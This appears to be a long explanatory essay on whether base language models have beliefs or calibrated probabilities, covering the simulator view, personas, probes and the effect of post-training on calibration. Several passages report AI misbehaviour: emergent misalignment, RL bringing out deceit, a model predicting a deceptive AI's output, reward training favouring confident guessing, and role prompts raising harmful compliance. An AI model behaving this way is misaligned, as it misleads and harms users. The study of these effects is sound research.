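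### What would show that a frame-free probability exists?

If a model represents the probability that breaking a mirror brings bad luck independently of who is speaking, a probe of its activations should give roughly the same number, close to zero, whether the claim appears in an encyclopedia, a forum post or a novel. To check this, researchers should fit the probe on some kinds of document and test it on others, including documents whose speakers usually say the opposite of the truth.

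The number would also have to be calibrated to the facts, which the ranking scores in the persona tests don't measure. If a novel lowered a probe's probability from 0.9 to 0.2 for every true claim and from 0.1 to 0.05 for every false one, the probe would still rank every true claim above every false one within the novel, even though its probabilities depended heavily on the frame.

The probe might instead detect the answer expected from one trusted source, and this is harder to rule out. Joshi and colleagues' small arithmetic model computed both the true and the false answer. A large model might likewise represent the answer expected from an encyclopedia and the one expected from a forum, without representing which is right. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong, so their data can't distinguish the truth from the assistant's opinion.

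An artificial corpus could show whether a probe finds a source's opinion or a conclusion that the model draws from all the evidence. The corpus's most reliable source would be wrong about a few claims, and other documents would contain evidence that implies the right answers. Researchers would train a base model on this corpus, fit a probe to claims that the source gets right, and apply it to the few that the source gets wrong. If the probe repeated the source's errors, it would have found the source's opinion. If it gave the right answers in every frame, the model would have combined the evidence into a representation that isn't tied to any one writer.

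Researchers would then have to show that the model uses the number. Raising it for one claim should make an honest narrator more likely to assert that claim and a habitual liar less likely. If both became more likely to assert it, the intervention would have directly changed what the model says next, rather than changing a belief that both speakers' lines depend on.

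## What do these probabilities mean on the simulator view?

The *simulator view* holds that a base model has no beliefs of its own about the subject of a text. The model imitates the process that would have produced the text, often a writer or a character, and any beliefs belong to that writer or character. Andreas expresses a version of this idea in discussing the toy encyclopedia, where a model trained on conflicting writers need not hold a belief as a whole. If this view is right, researchers may never find a probability that stays the same in every frame.

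### The model and the character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies the view to chatbots built from base models. A hidden introduction describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the script. Shanahan and colleagues use *simulator* for the combination of the base model, the procedure that draws tokens from it and the user interface, and *simulacra* for the characters it produces. The simulator has no beliefs or goals, though a character can appear to have them. For example, the assistant says that Paris is the capital of France because a knowledgeable assistant would say so.

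Proponents of the simulator view compare the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a student who passes an exam and one who fails it. Either result measures only the student's knowledge. Similarly, a wrong answer from a base model may show only that the prompt produced a character who gets the question wrong.

The comparison with an actor is less exact, because an actor knows the part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot never picks an object. It only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the person gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A chatbot that first wrote the object down in hidden notes would avoid this. A base model likewise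 does not commit to one character. Many characters fit the text so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. If s stands for a character, the weight P(s | text) in the mixture formula is that character's probability given the text so far.

Shanahan and colleagues aim to provide a vocabulary for describing the network's behaviour, and take no position on whether the network explicitly represents these characters. According to *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), the benefit of this vocabulary is that it lets us use humanlike terms "with a degree of impunity". For example, we can write that a character believes the Earth is flat without implying that the network believes anything.

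### What a 70% reports

Andreas describes how text comes about in three steps. A population supplies a writer with certain beliefs and desires, the writer forms an intention to communicate something, and the intention leads to words. A probability for the words therefore combines uncertainty about who the writer is, what that writer believes and what the writer would say. For a question with the answer "yes" or "no", we can write this as

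P("yes" | text) = Σ_w P(w | text) × Σ_b P(b | w, text) × P("yes" | b, w, text)

where w is the writer and b is what the writer believes about the question.

Suppose the writer of a page, who is either a vet or a guide at a bullring, answers the question "Does the colour red make bulls angry?" The correct answer is "no", since bulls react to the movement of the cape. Every writer who believes the myth answers "yes". Vets who don't believe it answer "no", but a quarter of the guides who don't believe it answer "yes" anyway, because visitors enjoy the myth. The numbers are invented.

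| Writer | Weight | Believes the story | "Yes" if a believer | "Yes" if not | "Yes" overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vet | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Guide | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The probability of "yes" is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.70. The probability that the writer believes the story is 0.66, and the probability that the story is true is close to zero.

We can also calculate how much each kind of uncertainty contributes. The variance of a yes/no event with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 here. On average, learning who the writer is would reduce it by 0.09, and then learning what that writer believes would reduce it by another 0.09. The remaining 0.03 comes from the guides who don't believe the story and may or may not tell it.

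We can't infer this breakdown from the 0.70 alone. A model should also output 0.70 if 70% of the possible writers always answer "yes" and the rest always answer "no", or if every possible writer is a guide who disbelieves the story but tells it to 70% of visitors.

The rest of the page can help tell these cases apart. In the example, "yes" raises the guide's weight from 80% to 97%, while "no" lowers it to 40%. The answer should therefore change the model's predictions about other bullring myths on the same page. If the writer were known to be that one guide, who decides afresh for each visitor whether to tell the story, the answer would give little information about the other myths.

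Facts affect the total mainly through what writers believe. When a text implies an honest writer who is certain to know the answer, such as a biographer stating a birth year, uncertainty about the writer's belief is the same as uncertainty about the fact. This would explain how the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested on quiz questions could be calibrated to the facts without having any beliefs of their own.

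### Three ways to be wrong

Shanahan and colleagues use the distinction between model and character to sort false answers. A chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might name France, the 2018 winner, as the current champion. On their account, it is playing a truthful person speaking from the standpoint of 2018. They compare this to a good-faith mistake. A chatbot can also give a false answer because it is playing a deceiver or making something up.

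They propose to tell these cases apart by generating the answer many times. An invented answer should vary widely between samples, while a good-faith mistake should stay much the same. A deceiver's answer may also stay the same within one conversation but change with the listener. In their example, a dishonest car dealer has one customer who knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another who knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer would lie to each about what that customer doesn't know, so an investigator who played both could catch the lies.

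The test is less reliable when the writer's identity is uncertain. In the bull example, repeated sampling would give 70% "yes" and 30% "no", although none of the simulated writers is making anything up. The answers vary because the samples come from different writers, most of whom state a settled opinion. A researcher would have to specify the writer first, for example with a signature, and then check whether the answers still vary.

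### Asking for the truth

If the simulator view is right, a prompt to a base model can only make certain documents more likely, and there is no way to request the truth directly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* explains this by comparing the training corpus to the output of a camera. The world produces text, people collect and filter some of it, and the model learns to predict what the camera records. A prompt adds something to the recording, so it can specify that a page claims to have the correct answer, but not that the answer is correct.

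Even the word "truth" can therefore make false claims more likely, because a heading like "The truth about vaccines" may be more common on conspiracy sites than in medical journals.

The same paper gives an example from GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), the model wrote that, unfortunately, there was no single solution. This is a sensible prediction, since an article with that title probably wouldn't contain a full solution. When the title began with "ARC Technical Report", after an AI safety research group, the model wrote an introduction to a report that supposedly presented a full solution. The new title changed the claim, but it is much less clear that it led to better ideas. GPT-3.5 was also post-trained, so the example is only suggestive for base models.

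### Asking for more than any writer knows

The problem is harder when no writer in the corpus knows the answer. Suppose a page announces a confirmed cure for Alzheimer's disease, and a model gives odds of 999 to 1 that such a page is a story, an advertisement or a hoax. If the page also includes a detailed table of trial results, which is 50 times as likely to appear in a genuine report as in a page of the other kinds, the odds are still about 20 to 1 that the page isn't genuine. The model should then predict an invented cure, even if it could work out a real one.

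A model may be able to work out something that it doesn't state. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the simulator has at least the combined capacities of all its characters. A base model can combine a chemist's knowledge with a historian's, although perhaps no single writer has both. Prediction can also be harder than writing. An author can choose two large prime numbers, multiply them, and print the product followed by the factors. To predict the factors, a model would have to factorise the product, which the author never had to do. Training can therefore reward abilities that writers lack, but a model uses them only if the document implied by the prompt calls for them.

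Dating the document in the future might help, since later writers should know more, but the model may treat such a document as fiction. An informal test in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is weak evidence of this. A GPT-3.5 model judged whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, and it often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing else in the text indicated the date. But its judgments were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

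The paper also suggests remedies. A prompt could include more evidence that the document is genuine, such as favourable reviews from reliable sources. Developers could label training documents with their dates and web addresses, or train on them in chronological order so that the model always predicts text later than anything it has seen.

Better evidence of quality can create a different problem, because the most likely author of an exceptional document may be an AI. An exceptionally strong chess game was probably the work of top human players in 1990, but almost certainly the work of a computer by 2022. In one sample, GPT-3.5 ended an essay on the future of AI by stating that an AI had written it. The main risk discussed in the paper is that a model asked for work beyond human ability could predict what a deceptive AI would write. This matters for calibration because the implied author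 may make the errors of an earlier language model instead of those of a person.

### Do all the characters share one body of knowledge?

One rival reading is that a base model has knowledge of its own, which every character draws on. *Conditioning Predictive Models* supports this reading. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a model cannot predict a soldier's letter without also predicting the war, the weather and the post. The paper therefore argues that large models probably don't simulate only one author at a time, but have a model of the world, with more detail about the writer's immediate surroundings than about distant events.

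Sharing this knowledge also leaves a network more room for other things. Novelists, journalists and tourists all write about Dublin, and storing the city's location once takes less space than storing it separately for each kind of writer.

Andreas quotes a sample from a post-trained version of GPT-3 that fits this reading. Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the text describes Pat as a physicist, Pat predicts that the two will fall at the same rate. When it describes Pat as new to the demonstration, Pat predicts that the ball will land first, and the narrator adds that this is wrong because the chamber contains no air. The second continuation contains both Pat's mistake and the correct answer. But a narrator who knows physics is also a character, so the sample doesn't show that the knowledge exists outside every character.

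Some philosophers go further and argue that models may have beliefs. A common objection is that training rewards only predicting words. Goldstein and Levinstein reject this as a reason to deny that models represent the world. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain that a system can track the truth in order to achieve another goal. For example, a model that keeps track of who is in which room will predict a detective novel better. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes a shorter argument, that models know things about the world because they reliably answer many questions about it, and that knowing something implies believing it.

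The same paper also presents a difficulty, because beliefs, unlike some other representations, are judged by whether they are true. Someone who believes Paris is in Spain is mistaken, but someone who only daydreams about it is not. Log loss instead scores a base model on how well it predicts text. In the mirror example, it penalised a model for being more sceptical than the writers in the corpus.

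Neither argument settles the matter, because the two readings are partly compatible. A model could use one representation of the world to imitate many characters and still output the probability of what a character writes. Shared knowledge conflicts only with the stronger claim that nothing behind the characters resembles a belief.

Researchers could test for shared knowledge by teaching a base model a new fact, such as the closure of a bridge, only through encyclopedia articles, and then asking it to continue stories about local drivers. If the model draws on a shared body of knowledge, informed drivers should take another route, a driver who has been abroad should still head for the bridge, and a liar should send strangers there. If the model had learned the fact thoroughly but used it only when writing encyclopedia-style text, this would be evidence against shared knowledge.

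### Do language models have degrees of confidence?

Another reading is that it is too early to attribute degrees of confidence, which philosophers call *credences*, to language models. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, take credences to be real mental states that, together with desires, cause behaviour. They argue that researchers who describe a model as 70% confident usually mean this literally. As evidence, they quote researchers who want honest models and warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the model's own confidence is distinct from the imitation.

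Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. Credences might explain how a model navigates a simulated building from text commands, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes that separate true statements from false ones are also inconclusive, because if a model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could detect those instead. And even if a model does represent true and false, that representation need not come in degrees, as credences do.

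Even if credences exist, researchers may not be measuring them. When a model states its confidence in words, it picks the figure at random from several possible ones. Asking many times gives a more stable result, but that result depends on the sampling settings. One setting, the *temperature* T, makes each token's new probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its original probability. A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 might do so 84% of the time at 0.5 and 60% at 2. Another setting discards unlikely tokens and can make the answer "yes" every time. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and discarding nothing. But they find no positive reason to think that the resulting frequencies reveal a credence.

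The remaining method uses the token probabilities directly, which requires a rule for converting them into confidence in a claim. Suppose a model, asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40 and other affirmative answers 0.15. "No" gets 0.15, other negative answers 0.05, "probably" 0.12, and unrelated words 0.13. Keeling and Street consider three rules, which give different results for these invented numbers:

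| Rule | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The probability of "Yes" | 0.40 |
| The total for all affirmative answers | 0.55 |
| Affirmative answers as a share of all affirmative and negative ones | 0.73 |

The rule based on "Yes" alone ignores words with the same meaning. The total for all affirmative answers treats unrelated words as doubts. The share leaves out "probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of writing "probably" with a 40% chance of writing "Yes". All three rules also have the problem that the probabilities change when the question becomes "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although the claim is the same.

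The simulator view explains some of these difficulties. Different people may ask the two versions of the question, and their pages may continue differently, so a good predictor of text need not give an answer the same probability after both. "Probably" is another thing a writer might say. On this view, the token probabilities at a temperature of 1 measure how likely each continuation is, and they fail only as measures of a credence. The view doesn't explain every difficulty, because a model may also react to differences in wording that don't affect how real pages continue, which would be an error in predicting text.

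Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two probing methods for measuring a model's beliefs, including the contrast-consistent search of Burns and colleagues, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, concluded that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe. These results concern the measurements and do not show that models lack beliefs. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a summary of the 2023 work, Levinstein and Herrmann also reject arguments that language models cannot have beliefs, and call whether they do a largely empirical question.

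Evidence that a model has credences would have to connect a number inside the model to its behaviour. Suppose researchers found a number that stayed the same across paraphrases and speakers, and raising it made an honest adviser recommend a bet, a cautious one drop a warning and a swindler offer worse odds. The characters would be acting on the same degree of confidence for different ends. This would be strong evidence against the sceptics, because a mere tendency to write "yes" would not produce all three changes.

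### Does the simulator view predict anything?

Critics can also object that the simulator view fits almost any output. It can attribute a true answer to a knowledgeable character, a false one to a mistaken character, and an incoherent one to a bad writer. The World Cup example has this weakness. A chatbot that names France may be playing someone from 2018, but training data that ended too early would explain the answer equally well, and the character adds nothing to that explanation. The mixture formula doesn't answer the objection, because it holds for any way of dividing a corpus into sources.

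The simulator view makes predictions if we specify the writers in advance. In the bull example, changing the corpus so that vets and guides are equally common should lower the probability of "yes" from 0.70 to 0.475. Adding a vet's signature should lower it to 0.10. Researchers could train a model on such a corpus to check. If the model fitted other text well but its probability of "yes" stayed near 0.70 whatever the mix of writers, the simulator view would be wrong about that model.

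Some existing results deviate slightly from the prediction. Krestnikov's model favoured correct solutions over equally common random errors, which a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would not do. But the preference disappeared when the errors were consistent, so it may arise because networks learn regular patterns more easily, not because they generally tend towards the truth.

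The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because a language model's output can affect its successors, whereas the laws of physics don't change in response to the events they govern. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation from a chatbot and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those. If a false claim spread this way, it would become more common in the corpus, and a later model could be better calibrated to the text but less accurate about the facts.

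Defenders of the simulator view answer the charge that it is empty with experiments from 2025 and 2026. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as training on insecure code, leads to broad misbehaviour. They argue that someone who deliberately gives people insecure code is probably malicious in other ways too, so the training examples are evidence for a malicious character, and the model should produce more of what such a character would write. If training taught the model only a specific habit, the effect should stay within programming. The *persona selection model* applies similar reasoning to the training of assistants in general.

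The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment were surprised by it and were not testing the simulator view. Defenders of the view regard this as a strength, since nobody chose the experiments to favour it. One defender had also warned, more than a year earlier, that reinforcement learning could bring out deceit and other bad habits that a model had learned from human writing. But nobody guided by the view ran the experiments first, and a general warning is easier to match to a result once the result is known. Sturgeon and colleagues explain the effect differently, suggesting that the training changes the model's picture of the world. The experiments also mostly used post-trained models, and Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after post-training.

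A fairer test would fix the prediction before training. Researchers could measure which traits occur together among the writers in a corpus, including unrelated traits such as frequent use of semicolons and distrust of dentists. They would then train a base model on one trait from each pair and check whether the other became more common in its output. If it did, even for pairs with no other connection, that would answer the objection that the simulator view makes no predictions. If the model instead became generally worse or more hostile, regardless of what the corpus implied about such writers, the view would have failed at the kind of prediction its defenders say it can make.

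## Does training a model as an assistant fix the implied author?

Post-training usually has at least two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the replies in example conversations between a user and an assistant, using the same log loss as in pretraining. In later stages, developers replace log loss with a reward for good replies. These two kinds of training change the model's probabilities differently, and the mixture formula, which averages the predictions of all possible writers, helps to distinguish their effects.

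### A new weight and a new objective

Supervised fine-tuning shifts weight towards one speaker, the assistant. In the invented mirror example, an encyclopedia, a forum and a novel together gave "seven years of bad luck" a probability of 0.50. Suppose fine-tuning adds an assistant who would repeat the superstition only 2% of the time, gives this speaker a weight of 0.95, and leaves the other three to share the rest in their old proportions. The probability falls to

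0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.044

The model has learned nothing new about mirrors, but if it treated 100 superstitions this way, its probabilities would imply that about 4 were true, instead of 50. None is true, so the shift in weight has improved calibration to the facts. The improvement depends on the speaker, and would be smaller if the assistant agreed with superstitious users.

A reward has a different effect. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions, each with two possible answers, and the answer it favours is right 70% of the time. Log loss is lowest if the model gives that answer a probability of 0.70. If training instead pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that gives its favourite with probability p earns on average

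0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This keeps rising until p reaches 1, so the best policy is to give the favoured answer every time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a related argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks reward confident guessing because they score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's earlier probability by e^(average reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If β is 0.1, the odds of the favoured answer rise from 7:3 to about 127:1, a probability of 99%, although the answer is still right only 70% of the time.

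After training as an assistant, the model no longer forecasts what some writer in a corpus would say. When the assistant's reply is sampled from the model itself at a temperature of 1, the model's probabilities automatically match the frequencies of that text. The only informative test left is whether the probabilities are calibrated to the facts.

### Three versions of one Mistral model

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned on instructions with log loss, and the fine-tuned version after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Only the DPO version was markedly miscalibrated. Their theory allows for this result because it predicts calibration only for training with log loss.

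The DPO stage also introduced new training data, which could have caused some of the damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reduces this problem by training Qwen3 4B on the same data with different methods. Training with log loss produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The model was already an assistant before this training, so being an assistant does not by itself prevent good calibration.

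Other results suggest that supervised fine-tuning also does some harm to calibration. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 2 on trivia questions, using the checkpoints its developers released after each stage of training. After every stage of post-training, the model was worse calibrated than the base model.

The results may disagree because the two papers measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers and grouped them by meaning, whereas Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the tokens in one answer. Suppose an answer has four tokens of phrasing and one token that states the fact, and the model gives the fact token a probability of 0.5. If fine-tuning on a uniform style raises the probability of each phrasing token from 0.60 to 0.95, the average rises from 0.58 to 0.86, although the model is no more certain of the fact.

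Phrasing probably isn't the whole explanation. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Mistral and Llama models through the same training stages and found that probabilities became more concentrated at each one, even on the first token of the answer. DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers had by far the largest effects, multiplying one count of confident errors by up to 13.7. There is therefore good evidence that rewards damage calibration, but the effect of supervised fine-tuning is less clear.

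### Is it the chat format or the model?

If post-training only made the assistant the likely speaker in a chat, removing the chat format should restore the base model's calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested this on six base models and the assistant version of each. Both versions received the same multiple-choice questions as plain text, and the assistant also received them as a chat. The table shows the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

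| Model | Base, plain text | Assistant, plain text | Assistant, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

About five sixths of the average increase remained in plain text, so most of the damage does not depend on the chat format. Post-training also made the models more accurate, by almost 4 points on average in plain text. However, if post-training contained many bare exam questions, such a question may now imply the assistant as its author even without the chat format.

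The implied speaker still affects a model's confidence after it has been trained as an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave assistant models a question with one of its four options as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They placed the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. On average, the models gave an answer a probability of being correct that was 16 points higher when it was in the assistant's turn. With a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. The researchers tested all four options in both turns, so the assistant's answers were right no more often than the user's. The models may have learned that an assistant's answers are usually right, but here that expectation made their calibration worse.

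### Is there a default speaker?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the theory that post-training selects a speaker. It starts from the simulator view and adds that post-training refines one of the simulated characters, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues collect evidence from other studies rather than report a new experiment.

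In inoculation prompting, for example, the user's request in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, and training on that code does not lead to emergent misalignment. One reason comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to add a vulnerability that nobody asked for. Seeing one then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. When the user asks for the vulnerability, both programmers would write it, so the code is not evidence for either.

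Statements about a character can have a similar effect. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues in which a model was trained on many paraphrases of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Some behaviour fits the theory less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, denied it in its answer, and then corrected itself, which people seldom do. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the model failing to combine contradictory beliefs about the Assistant, an explanation that would be hard to rule out. They are unsure how complete the theory is, and leave open whether a model could have goals that belong to none of its characters.

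Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default speaker in the activations of three assistant models. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had it answer the same 240 questions in each. For every role that a model played well enough, they averaged the model's activations into a vector. These vectors differed most along a direction running from fantastical characters to professional ones such as reviewers. The default assistant was almost at the professional end of this direction, and nearer the middle of the other main directions.

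The researchers then defined the assistant axis as the difference between the default assistant's average activations and the average over all roles. When they pushed activations away from the assistant, the models more readily took on other identities. For example, when Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked about its origins, it normally answered that it was a language model, but with its activations pushed this way, it said it was born in São Paulo.

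So the models have a default speaker, the assistant, but prompts and conversations can move them away from it. With no harmful role in the prompt, they gave harmful answers to harmful questions at most 4.5% of the time. Prompts that assigned a role likely to comply raised this to between 65% and 89%. Even when nobody asked for a role, the models drifted from the assistant in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, though they stayed close to it on coding questions. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant.

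### The assistant as a point of comparison

The default speaker may also influence how a model judges other speakers. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then answered, as each persona and as the unmodified assistant, whether it had written the summaries.

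As the assistant, the model gave a probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to having written the pirate's. For two personas judging each other's text, the probabilities could differ widely. As the pirate, the model gave a probability of 0.97 to having written the dragon's text, but as the dragon it gave only 0.30 to having written the pirate's.

To explain these judgements, G. used entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

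H = −Σ p × ln p

A low value means that the model is nearly certain what comes next. If a persona decided by comparing itself with the actual writer, its claims should depend on the difference between its own entropy on the text and the writer's. For distinctive personas such as the pirate, this predicted almost nothing. A better predictor was

H(assistant reading the text) − H(persona reading the text)

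On this measure, a text counts as the pirate's if it is easier to predict for a pirate than for the assistant, whoever wrote it. G. also tried each of the other personas as the reference point in place of the assistant. The assistant was among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive personas.

This resembles a Bayesian test with two candidates, the current persona and the default speaker. A model that works this way would judge authorship badly when the real alternative is a third speaker. But the evidence is correlational and comes from a single model, and entropy is related to, but not the same as, the likelihoods used in Bayes' rule. For personas close to the assistant, neither the assistant nor the base model served as the reference.

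### Do findings carry over to base models?

Much of the evidence on personas, sources and role-play comes from assistant models, so applying it to base models requires knowing which properties the two share. The best evidence on this comes from running the same test on the base and assistant versions of a model.

Some representations of speakers seem to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main directions in the Gemma 2 base model as in its assistant version. This match could partly reflect the texts, because the base model was reading answers that the assistant version had written, and these differed between roles. Their steering experiment gives stronger evidence. They took the assistant axis from two assistant models, steered the matching base models along it, and let them continue phrases such as "My job is to". The continuations more often described therapists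 and consultants and less often people with a religious purpose. The base models apparently already had a direction for helpful professionals, which post-training then used.

*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) separated personas by removing parts of the network in both the base and assistant versions of Llama 2 13B. On a measure of wealth-seeking, the base model scored between 54.5% and 66%, depending on the method, and the assistant scored 0.5 to 5 points higher. Hu and colleagues claim that models learn to follow persona prompts during instruction tuning. This is compatible with the first result, because a model can represent a persona without treating a prompt as a request to adopt it.

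Other effects differ sharply between the base and assistant versions of a model. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested both versions of Llama 3.1 70B on replies written by the assistant version and by four other assistants. The assistant version had much lower entropy on its own replies than on the others, especially in the assistant's turn. The base version's entropy was almost the same on all the replies, and matching the reader's persona to the writer's also had much less effect on its entropy.

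G. and Lindsey followed the change through the training of OLMo 3 32B. The base model showed no such gap. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap appeared only in the assistant's turn, as would be expected if training had shifted weight towards one speaker. After DPO, it also appeared in the user's turn and in plain text, and reinforcement learning widened it. The later stages therefore changed more than the model's response to the chat format.

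In one test, G. and Lindsey asked an assistant and a base model to discuss any food, but started the reply with "Haggis is". The assistant's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same opening followed a request to describe haggis, while the base model's was lower. G. and Lindsey suggest that the assistant's choice of another food was already fixed before its first word, whereas the base model could have written about many foods until the opening narrowed the choice. In 50 samples per request, the assistant did choose the same topic far more often than the base model, for foods and for seven other subjects.

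Base models also seem better at adopting different frames. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared machine-written English with human texts of different genres. A Llama 3.1 base model matched the human texts most closely overall, while an instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 wrote some of its texts in nearly the same style even though the human originals varied.

These comparisons suggest that evidence from assistants applies only partly to base models. If role-play changes how an assistant represents a claim, a base model may well have similar representations of speakers. But the size of the effect will probably differ, and a base model is unlikely to show behavior that depends on returning to a default speaker, such as the factual answers that Gemma gave after finishing a story. Good calibration in a base model is also no reason to trust its assistant version's probabilities.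 None of these studies compares the probability of the same claim across frames in both versions of a model.

Tan and colleagues used the two versions together. They let the assistant answer, then gave the question and answer to its base model and used the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. On trivia questions, this reduced the calibration error from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, the errors were still 0.25 and 0.32, so the base model's probabilities were better calibrated than the assistant's but not always well calibrated.
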